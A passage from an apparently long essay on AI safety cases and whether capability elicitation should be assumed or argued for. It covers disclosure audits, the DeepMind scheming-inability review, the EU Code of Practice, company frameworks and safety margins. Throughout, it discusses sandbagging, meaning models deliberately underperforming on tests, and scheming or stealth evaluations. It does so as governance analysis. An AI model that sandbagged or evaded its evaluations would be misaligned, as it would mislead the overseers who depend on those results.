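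The choice also affects whether the developer has to explain a failure. Suppose a hobbyist later gets the model to find 30 of the 40 flaws. A developer who assumed adequate elicitation can reply that the conclusion always depended on that assumption, while one who argued for it made a false claim and has to explain which piece of evidence was wrong. Developers may prefer assumptions for this reason, which gives reviewers a reason to resist them.

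### When nobody states the assumption

Academic papers often omit the details a reader needs to judge elicitation. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models on practical tasks in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. They used a language model to screen 112,303 records from 2022 to early 2026, which left 18,574 papers, and to extract the test settings from the 4,766 whose full text they could retrieve. The table shows the share of these full texts that disclosed each detail, counting only papers to which the detail applied.

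| Detail | Share of full texts that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Use of tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.18% |

Abstracts were even less informative. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% stated in the abstract whether the mode was on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. Someone who reads in an abstract that AI fails at some kind of diagnosis will therefore rarely learn whether the model was allowed to reason at length.

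The share of papers that gave every applicable setting rose from 0.60% in 2023 to only 3.00% in 2026. Disclosure is also incomplete in leading journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 159 medical papers in such journals, which found that 49.1% gave the exact prompt and only 6.3% reported whether the model had web access.

These papers are not safety cases, and a paper that doesn't mention tools may not have used any. The full texts cover only about a quarter of the papers. But the figures matter when a safety case cites published research. A developer who cites ten papers in which models failed to find software flaws is also relying on ten test set-ups, most of which readers probably can't reconstruct. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, which would let a reviewer see whether the cited tests resembled what an attacker could do.

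An unstated assumption can also undermine a long, formal safety case. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaping fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct. The safety case that BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence prepared for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 should have caught this danger. Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

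That assumption never appeared as a claim that a reviewer could challenge, so nobody had to defend it. It would have been easy to challenge if someone had written it down. The Nimrods received permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling only in about 1989, so part of the 30-year record came from aircraft without a feature that contributed to the fire. A good record in one configuration is weak evidence of safety in another, just as a low score with one scaffold is weak evidence about what a model can do with a better one. AI developers may be tempted to make a similar assumption when a new model resembles one they have already released safely.

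But the Nimrod safety case also contained warnings that people failed to act on. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was among them. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. The precedent supports writing assumptions down, but labelling an unresolved problem helps only if someone reads the label and has the authority to stop the process.

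### What a confidence figure can add

A developer could show how strong it thinks the support for adequate elicitation is by giving a figure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculates how confidence in the parts of an argument affects confidence in the whole. Its example has seven parts: three claims supported by evidence and four side-claims. If the conclusion needs all seven and they are independent, the developer multiplies the seven confidence levels together. To reach 95% overall with equal confidence *p* in each part:

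p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

The developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each part. The study's example was taking a model offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack, not elicitation, but the arithmetic is the same for any argument with seven necessary parts.

Suppose an inability argument has seven parts, one of which is that elicitation was adequate. The developer is 99.3% confident in each of the other six. These figures are invented:

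| Treatment of elicitation | Confidence in elicitation | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed true | 100% | About 96% |
| Supported as well as the other parts | 99.3% | 95% |
| Supported by weaker evidence | 80% | About 77% |

A developer who assumes that elicitation was adequate therefore gets a higher figure than one who supports that claim with almost perfect evidence. The 96% is accurate on the condition that elicitation was adequate. Quoted without that condition, it overstates confidence by 19 percentage points for a reader who puts the probability of adequate elicitation at 80%.

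The comparison looks worse for a thorough developer if it breaks the claim into parts. If the developer splits elicitation into the four claims used earlier, about effort, sandbagging, technical faults and other causes, and is 95% confident in each, its confidence in elicitation is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The overall figure is then 78%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that adding any uncertain claim lowers the total, so a more thorough case may score lower than a careless one. It criticises Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy, which allows authors to adjust the total upwards, as ad hoc and subjective. A regulator who ranked developers by their totals could reward those who assumed the most.

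The parts of a real argument are seldom independent. In the study's example, the same budget and staff might support several parts of the response to an attack. In an inability case, the same hurried team might choose the tasks and run the tests. But this dependence makes little difference when confidence in elicitation is 80%. Overall confidence can't exceed 80%, because the conclusion depends on that part, and it can't fall below about 76%, which is 100% minus the sum of the doubts about each part.

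The choice of 80% matters much more, and nobody has a reliable way to arrive at such a number. Of the 19 practitioners whose interviews the study cites, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that a single number could capture qualitative evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute totals and recommend using them for comparisons.

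The example is more useful for that purpose. Removing all doubt about the six parts other than elicitation would raise overall confidence from 77% to only 80%, while raising confidence in elicitation from 80% to 95% would raise it to about 91%. A reviewer who doesn't trust either total can still see that further work on elicitation would help more than work on the rest.

### Weak evidence in a complete-looking diagram

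A supported subclaim can make the diagram look complete when the evidence is weak, which is the opposite of the risk from an unstated assumption. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already believed. It criticises Goemans and colleagues' cyber template for placing evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough.

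*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* later filled in part of this branch with the seven-day response argument. It gave the three claims hypothetical confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80%, and added some doubt about the side-claims. Multiplying these together gave an overall confidence of about 20%. The example shows how a claim with evidence under it can seem settled until someone writes out the steps from the evidence to the claim.

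An elicitation subclaim can have the same defect. Suppose the developer in the vulnerability example claims that "the testers tried at least as hard as the novice could" and attaches a report. According to the report, the testers used 60 prompts that all asked the model to read the code, and they never let it run anything. Every claim in the diagram has support, and all the cited evidence exists. To find the problem, a reviewer has to open the report and know that running the code often helps.

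The amount of material can make a safety case harder to review. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers may have to dig through these documents to reconstruct the argument, and they can end up checking its presentation instead of its content. They also usually know less about the system than its developers, who may forget to explain what seems obvious to them. A developer who argues for elicitation in detail gives reviewers more to work through than one who states it as an assumption in a single line.

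AI tools may worsen the problem. A language model could write a page of elicitation subclaims, defeaters and replies in minutes, so the length and neatness of an argument are weaker signs of careful thought than they were when people had to write every line. Barrett and colleagues warn that safety cases can become detached from human understanding, partly because developers are under pressure to move quickly and partly because AI-generated documents can seem coherent even when nobody understands them.

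As a remedy, Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker write a short argument that their own understanding is good enough for the decision. The decision-maker would have to explain the safety case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. In the vulnerability example, an assessor might ask the executive what would probably happen to the score if the model could run the programs. An executive who has no idea should not approve the release based on the diagram. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unclear how well they would work.

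### What outside reviewers could see in Google DeepMind's case

The review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates these problems. DeepMind argued that a model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm through scheming. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances and its ability to use that knowledge. DeepMind then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities.

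DeepMind listed poor elicitation, sandbagging and later improvements in scaffolds among the reasons why low scores might understate the model's ability, so the six reviewers could see that its conclusion depended on elicitation. But according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind neither estimated the risk from these doubts nor explained why the risk was acceptable. Because DeepMind expected the case to hold in the near future, the reviewers inferred that it had accepted the doubts.

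They also found that the number of tests was a misleading measure of the strength of the evidence. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the 11. They thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it. They could make these judgements only because DeepMind had published the tests, a decision they praised.

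Most tests ran the model for a single session, whereas a deployed model might have memory, more tools and information gathered over many sessions. This gap was one reason the reviewers found only weak support for the claims about deployment. The safety case did not define the deployed system, so they could not compare the elicitation with the intended use, however carefully DeepMind had done the elicitation. The case also did not rule out sandbagging or quantify how much it could change the results.

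Missing information added work for the reviewers. The review took each of them about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, so they wrote their own definition of severe harm and their own description of the system, with 11 components. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for what was missing. A company that wants to release a model next week is unlikely to wait three months, so it needs to have this material ready before the review starts.

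The team's expertise seems to have mattered as well as the notation. Before any structured analysis, each member read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Together, these doubts covered many of the problems the team later described in detail, and members with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance noticed more. Two members then weighed the evidence with confirmation theory, the approach behind the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure. They found the exercise a useful discipline but could not use its results directly. This is one small team's account of its own work, but it suggests that reviewers need to know what good testing looks like even when the argument is clearly diagrammed.

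The review also reflects its method, Assurance 2.0, which counts missing side-claims as faults and which one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped to create. The reviewers judged the case as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way. The lack of evidence on sandbagging would still be a weakness under any notation.

DeepMind's openness made it easier to criticise. If it had published only a score and a conclusion, reviewers would have had fewer tests to count and no list of doubts to quote. The reviewers recognised that their criticism might discourage other developers from publishing safety cases. A regulator or customer could reduce this risk by treating an undisclosed test set-up as a worse fault than a disclosed doubt.

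Developers can follow much of the reviewers' advice whether they write elicitation as an assumption or as a subclaim. The reviewers want the prompts, scaffold and tools, an explanation of how the developer chose its thresholds, and a statement of which measures against sandbagging it did and did not use. They also want the developer to identify the weakest part of the argument and the evidence that would overturn it. But if the developer writes elicitation as an assumption, reviewers have to assemble the supporting argument that a subclaim would have included.

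### Whether reviewers notice the difference

The standard review method for GSN, as Yu and colleagues describe it, starts with the easiest checks. Reviewers make sure they understand the argument, look for structural errors, check that the wording is clear and complete, and finally challenge the reasoning. The structural check should catch a claim with no support, including an undeveloped one. An assumption should pass because it needs no support, and a subclaim with poor evidence would pass too. Reviewers who run out of time before the final stage could therefore miss both an implausible assumption and a badly supported subclaim.

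Yu and colleagues tested how well four language models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could use these criteria to review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but they also invented some and gave advice too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. All four models are now well behind the best available, so newer models would probably do better.

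The experiment compared models and ways of prompting them. It did not test whether reviewers question an assumption more readily than a claim with weak evidence, which a developer would need to know to choose between the forms. Researchers could test this by writing the vulnerability case in three versions, with elicitation as an assumption, a subclaim or a separate confidence argument. Each version would include the same test report, which would show that the model could not run code. The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to versions and record who found the problem, how long it took and how confident each reviewer was in the conclusion.

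They would also need three matching versions in which the testing was thorough. Otherwise, a form that made reviewers distrust every safety case would look like the best one.

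## What laws, standards and company frameworks ask for

Laws and company policies affect whether a developer can assume that its elicitation was adequate or has to argue for it. A rule may leave elicitation out, or it may require developers to do it, describe it, or give reasons for thinking it was adequate. Only the last requirement calls for an argument, so a developer that just has to describe its elicitation can still assume it was adequate.

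### The EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose models, those that may pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. Developers don't have to sign the Code. They may comply with the Act by other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed.

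Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to test their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The appendix suggests more test-time compute, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, elicitation must match what the relevant misuse actors could manage and how the model is expected to be used, including the scaffolds and tools that the developer plans for it or knows that people use with similar models. The European Commission counts these minimums among the provisions that cover AI agents.

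The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", the methods that developers of such models accept as best at the time. A developer therefore can't meet the standard just by doing what its competitors do. The standard is stricter than Goemans and colleagues' template, which accepts limited effort when the attacker is unsophisticated. In the vulnerability example, matching the novice's $1,000 would satisfy one of the minimums but not necessarily the wider requirement. The Code's recitals relax this slightly by accepting a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Such a method might be enough for a model that fails even very easy tasks.

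The full requirement applies to the assessment before release. During development, signatories can use lighter tests that need not follow the appendix, so a low score on one of them is much weaker support for an inability argument.

A signatory must normally give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must describe "how the model was elicited" and the access and resources the testers had. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited", and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

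Five samples may miss a fault. If a broken tool spoiled 10% of the runs, five random samples would include a spoiled run only 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask the developer for more samples, and would need 29 in total for a 95% chance of seeing a spoiled run.

The Model Report must also contain "a detailed justification" for accepting the risk, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In an inability case, the justification depends on adequate elicitation, so merely assuming it would leave a gap in the justification. But the Code does not expressly require an argument that elicitation was adequate. Under its closest rule, on record-keeping, a signatory that relies on a particular state-of-the-art method to comply must record its reasons for choosing that method and give them to the AI Office on request.

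The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Model access is especially useful for elicitation because the AI Office could try a better scaffold itself instead of relying on the developer's description.

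The public may see much less than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and needs only a high-level description of the results.

The Code also covers testers' working conditions, which affect how much they can elicit. Signatories must give testers enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The same provisions on time and resources apply to the independent evaluators whom signatories usually have to involve. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. This doesn't show a breach, because Anthropic may have used other evaluators, but it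 suggests that ordinary practice can fall well short of the Code's example.

### State laws in the United States

American state laws depend more on what developers have promised. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

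The law's effect on elicitation therefore depends largely on each framework's wording. Anyone with the run logs can check whether a company kept a promise to allow $1,000 of computing power for each test program, but a regulator will struggle to prove that it broke a promise of "appropriate" elicitation. Fines for broken promises may discourage companies from making specific ones.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate frontier developers, and the Illinois law adds audits. An audit would help most if the auditor judged whether the elicitation was good enough to support the company's conclusion. If the auditor checked only whether the company had followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework would pass easily. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, for example, provided for a third-party review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive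 outcomes".

### How company frameworks score on elicitation

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 by the non-profit SaferAI, rates twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company justifies its claim that its elicitation is thorough enough to match potential attackers' efforts. For full marks, the company has to explain why its methods would give an upper bound on what those attackers could get from the model, and give details such as how much computing power it uses for fine-tuning.

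| Score | Companies | Reason, or general meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | OpenAI | Outlines several elicitation strategies with nuance and expertise |
| 75% | Anthropic, Microsoft | Recognise the need to match realistic attackers and list some methods, but give no figures |
| 50% | G42, Google DeepMind, Meta | Decent information, with important gaps |
| 25% | Amazon | Limited information |
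| 0% | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | Show no awareness that elicitation should match attackers |

The median on this criterion is 37.5%, about twice the median overall score of 18%. So companies do better on elicitation than on most other subjects, although five of the twelve scored zero. The criterion contributes only about 1.5% of a company's overall score under SaferAI's weighting, so the overall ranking gives little information about elicitation.

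Magic scored zero, even though Zhang says its policy describes an attacker's skill, time and computing budget unusually precisely. A company can specify an attacker without explaining how its tests would match that attacker, but an inability argument requires both the specification and the explanation.

A second criterion bears even more directly on the choice between an assumption and a subclaim. It rates companies on whether they state the technical assumptions behind their measures against loss of control, such as "no undetected sandbagging", and justify those assumptions by stress-testing them and reporting their confidence in the results. Google DeepMind scored 50% because it acknowledged that such measures rest on assumptions but did not state the assumptions behind specific measures. Meta scored 25%, and the other ten companies scored 10% or less.

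Outside checks are weak too. No company scored above 25% for letting independent experts vet its test methods. Anthropic scored highest, at 50%, for having outsiders repeat or take over the tests, but these arrangements were discretionary. A company could therefore promise good elicitation without giving any outsider a firm right to check it.

The ratings cover written commitments, not what companies do in practice or whether a promised method works, so a company with excellent testers and a short policy would score badly. The raters reviewed one another's scores, but deciding whether a passage deserves 50% or 75% still takes judgement.

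### The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's high score reflects caution about its own tests. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the 2025 framework as treating "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound. To make an inability argument under this framework, OpenAI would need some reason to think the model's true capability is not much higher than measured.

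*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticises the framework for not discussing the details of the capability tests. This is compatible with the 90% rating, because a company can describe its general strategies well without committing to a budget or scaffold for a particular test. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI lists sandbagging as one of its "Research Categories", for which it promises further work on elicitation techniques.

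In August 2026, OpenAI applied the framework to Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model, based on internal tests and expert assessments. This wording puts the burden of proof on showing that the model lacks the capabilities, as an inability argument requires. OpenAI stopped relying on the model's inability without waiting for a demonstration of the dangerous capabilities.

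In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). It applies the "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation. Anthropic had published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. A reviewer who wants to know which elicitation promises are legally enforceable therefore has to check a company's compliance document as well as its better-known policy.

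The rating of Anthropic covers version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company has since replaced. An earlier version of the policy allowed Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds", which is the conclusion of an inability argument.

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic justified the change by arguing that it would fall behind less careful competitors if it alone slowed down to add safeguards, and that the old policy had created perverse incentives. Those incentives are relevant to elicitation because burdensome duties give a developer another reason to hope for a low test score.

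Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has a long section on risk reports. It covers their contents, redactions, and how Anthropic chooses outside reviewers and gives them access. A risk report is closer to a safety case than a list of scores is, because reviewers can judge the reasoning as well as the results, as METR did with an Anthropic report in 2026.

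According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Google DeepMind's framework at least uses the term "safety case", for the outcome of the company's assessment of risks and controls. But the raters found that Google DeepMind relies heavily on discretionary wording, such as updating safety cases "if deemed necessary". The company no longer commits to a fixed testing schedule, so the framework sets no deadline for repeating elicitation with newer tools.

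### Whether the evidence appears in system cards

A framework's promises are useful to a reviewer only if the developer later provides the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the Code's Appendix 3.2. It finds disclosed elicitation techniques for three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and marks the other five (Llama 4, Grok-4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max) "Not Mentioned".

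Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests, five attempts per question in some virology tests, and prompts that its testers had revised after studying failures. It also tested helpful-only versions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI reported 12 attempts per challenge in some cyber tests. It also listed custom post-training, scaffolds and prompting "where relevant", but did not specify in the system card which evaluations used which technique. This makes the list hard to use, because a reviewer assessing a low biology score needs to know what the testers did in that test.

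Google DeepMind gave some of the most specific figures. In tests of machine-learning research, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. Both add up to about 32 hours, so the comparison shows how much the result depends on how that time is divided. This helps support a subclaim about time budgets, but it doesn't show what the model could do with a much larger total.

A company's framework is a poor guide to what the company discloses about elicitation. Meta's framework scored 50% for justifying its elicitation, the same as Google DeepMind's, but the Future of Life Institute found no elicitation techniques in Meta's disclosures about Llama 4. The comparison covers only public documents, so a developer may have given the AI Office more information. It also records which techniques developers mention, not how well they used them.

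The more recent documents from the three leading companies also describe elicitation more fully than they justify it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't establish how many of the refused biology questions the model could have answered. Anthropic's account of its Mythos 5.2 exercises doesn't specify what score would have counted as dangerous, and Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't estimate the risk from poor elicitation.

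### Reporting standards and government guidance

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a voluntary standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. Three of them concern elicitation:

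| What the report covers | For half a point | For a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the testers used, and whether any matches the released model | Also an estimate of the difference in ability, if they tested only other versions |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether the testers tried to get round them | Also how hard they tried, or why they didn't |
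| Elicitation methods | The prompts, sampling, tools and scaffolds used in each evaluation | Also detailed methods, limits on time or tokens, and any fine-tuning data |

GPT-5's system card, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, would probably not earn even half a point for elicitation methods, because McCaslin and colleagues require a list of the methods used for each evaluation. They also note that a reader learns little from "custom fine-tuning" without the type of data and the method.

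Two other parts of the standard would help a reviewer of an inability argument. A developer should state which scores would rule out a dangerous ability and whether it chose them before the test. It should also report its results under different conditions, or state that it did not try any. In an invented example, a better scaffold and a larger budget together raise a model's average score from 47.3% to 63.7%. A reader who saw only the first figure would not know how much elicitation affected the score.

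McCaslin and colleagues deliberately judge the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. A report can earn every point with flawed tests if it includes the information readers need to find the flaws. The aim is for outsiders to "judge its adequacy themselves", so the developer has to supply the evidence but not the argument. If details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

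Before publishing the standard, the team tried it on several existing reports to check the wording, and had five people score two of those reports to see whether their scores agreed. These trials tested how usable the standard was and didn't measure how well the industry complies with it.

Government guidance on elicitation is mostly advice to evaluators. UK AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments, which McCaslin and colleagues recommend as a source of good practice. A developer that kept the records recommended by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would have most of the evidence for a subclaim about elicitation, but the Network's advice does not require it to write one. McCaslin and colleagues also cite the US AI Safety Institute's view that tests should resemble real misuse more closely than multiple-choice questions do, but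 the choice of tasks is a separate premise of the inability argument.

### What the rules imply for a safety case

The table classifies the main texts by what they require on elicitation.

| Text | Key words | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's Code, Appendix 3.2 | "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" | Do it |
| The Code's rules on Model Reports | "how the model was elicited" | Describe it to the AI Office |
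| The Code's rules on record-keeping | "justifications for choices" of methods | Give reasons on request |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Depends on the developer's promises |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A single round of elicitation is a "lower bound" | Do it, and don't treat the result as a ceiling |
| McCaslin and colleagues' standard | "in sufficient detail" | Describe it, voluntarily |

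A signatory to the EU Code has to do the elicitation work and describe it whatever form its safety case takes, so an assumption alone would not be enough. Putting the resulting records under a subclaim takes little extra work. The main addition is an explanation of why those methods were enough for the attacker in question, which a Model Report could omit even if it listed six techniques.

The Code's provisions also fit the subclaims in the vulnerability example fairly well. The duty to match misuse actors corresponds to C8.1, that the testers tried at least as hard as the novice could. The duty to minimise deception corresponds to part of C8.2, on sandbagging. The duty to provide engineers who can find bugs corresponds to C8.3, on technical faults. No provision directly corresponds to C8.x, the claim that no other cause of under-elicitation matters, so a developer could comply with them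 all and still have to assume C8.x.

A separate confidence argument is also compatible with the Code. Signatories can refer in the Model Report to documents they have already given the AI Office, so they could put the elicitation argument in its own document. They would have to make the link clear, because someone who starts with the Model Report must be able to follow the justification for accepting the risk.

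Each of these forms needs a date and a condition for reopening it. Under the Code, signatories have to update the Model Report if they have reason to believe that their justification has been materially undermined, for example by new tools, a larger computing budget or better test methods. For their most capable models, they usually have to update it at least every six months. An accepted residual doubt about future scaffolds already includes such a condition, but a developer that uses a subclaim or an assumption would have to add one.

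## Whether a safety margin can replace evidence of elicitation

A developer whose model scores far below the capability threshold may not need to know exactly how good its elicitation was. If much better testing would still have left the score under the threshold, moderate under-elicitation doesn't change the conclusion, and the developer can assume that elicitation was adequate to within a stated limit. The choice between an assumption and a subclaim would then matter only for models that score close to the threshold.

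### Putting a bound on the assumption

Suppose the model in the vulnerability example had found eight of the 40 flaws (20%) instead of three, against a threshold of 20 flaws (50%). Poor elicitation would overturn the conclusion only if the testers had missed methods that add 30 percentage points, which would make the score 2.5 times as high. The developer can therefore replace the claim that elicitation was adequate with the weaker claim that no available method adds 30 points.

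In general, let *s* be the score, *T* the threshold and *e* the most that missed methods could add when an attacker combines them. The inability argument survives if:

e < T − s

This statement is easier to believe than the original because it allows for some mistakes. It is also easier to test, since a critic can refute it by building a scaffold that gets the model to 20 flaws. How much it allows for depends on the score:

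| Flaws found | Score | Gap to the threshold | Factor needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 42.5 points | 6.7 |
| 8 | 20% | 30 points | 2.5 |
| 18 | 45% | 5 points | 1.1 |

At 45%, the model would reach the threshold if it found two more flaws, which it might do with a slightly better prompt. The gap could also be due to chance. If the 40 programs are a random sample of similar programs, 18 successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 60%. The developer would need detailed evidence on prompts, tools and budgets, and even excellent evidence might not be enough.

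### Evidence for the bound

The claim that missed methods add less than 30 points still needs support, because the test does not show it. Some measured gains come close to that figure, including 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software problems and 28 points between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7. A 30-point margin may therefore be only just large enough.

A developer could record, for each of its earlier models, how far the best result within six months of release exceeded the result of the release test. If the new model is no different in kind from *n* earlier ones, the chance that its gain is the largest so far is 1/(n + 1). With 19 earlier models, all of which gained less than 30 points, the chance that the next gains 30 or more is at most 5%. Few developers have 19 comparable models. Newer models also gain more from large token budgets than older ones did, so a margin based on this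 record would probably be less safe than the calculation implies.

The average gain can also be misleading. Suppose 12 of the flaws the model missed are visible only when someone runs the program. Giving the model a tool to run it could then close the whole gap at once, even if every earlier improvement had added only a point or two.

A margin does not protect against sandbagging. A model that deliberately stops at eight flaws might be able to find nine or 39, so the gap between its score and the threshold is not evidence of its ability. The developer needs separate evidence on sandbagging, however low the score is.

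AISI advises less confidence in an inability argument as scores approach the threshold, partly for reasons other than elicitation. The tests may not represent the dangerous ability well, and the threshold may be wrong, so a system below it could still be unsafe. For more capable systems, AISI expects developers to need other arguments, such as one about safeguards against misuse. Those arguments usually still include some inability claims, for example that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

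One margin may therefore have to cover several sources of uncertainty. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous at 28 flaws, and the developer sets the threshold at 20 in case the tasks are unrepresentative. If the developer also counts the eight-flaw difference as protection against a better scaffold, it has counted the same margin twice. In a template for company safety frameworks, METR sets thresholds conservatively to allow for unrepresentative tasks, because simple benchmarks only approximate risky capabilities.

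Lower thresholds lead developers to restrict some harmless models. When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in 2025, it acknowledged that they might occasionally affect legitimate requests. These drawbacks give a company a reason to set its thresholds no lower than it has to.

### How companies and the EU have used margins

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, mentioned a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. With its techniques, it could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

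The same review found that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought substantial under-elicitation was unlikely. But a developer can't rely on a safety margin to make up for weak elicitation unless it can measure that margin.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a qualitative limit on its assumption about future elicitation. Testers had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. The policy included headroom in case someone stole the model or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, though Anthropic conceded that these effects were very difficult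 to estimate. Researchers also had to show that they could not elicit sufficiently useful results with a realistic attacker's resources, so the headroom supplemented the elicitation evidence.

For automated AI research, the policy used easier tasks as an early warning. Anthropic could rule out the dangerous level by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This threshold is conservative, but it works only while models fail the tasks. Once a model passes, the developer has to test for the dangerous ability itself, which may be much harder to measure.

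The EU Code of Practice requires its signatories to use a safety margin. According to the text in *AI Act Documents*, the margin must be appropriate for the risk and take account of possible under-elicitation, capability improvements after the assessment and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The requirement to consider historical accuracy would give a developer a reason to keep the record of past gains described above. The Code doesn't set a figure for the margin, and a large margin can't replace its separate requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation.

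### Decisions to treat a model as capable

When the margin becomes too small to trust, a developer can stop arguing that the model is unable to cause harm and rely on safeguards instead. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic expected there might be a substantial period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

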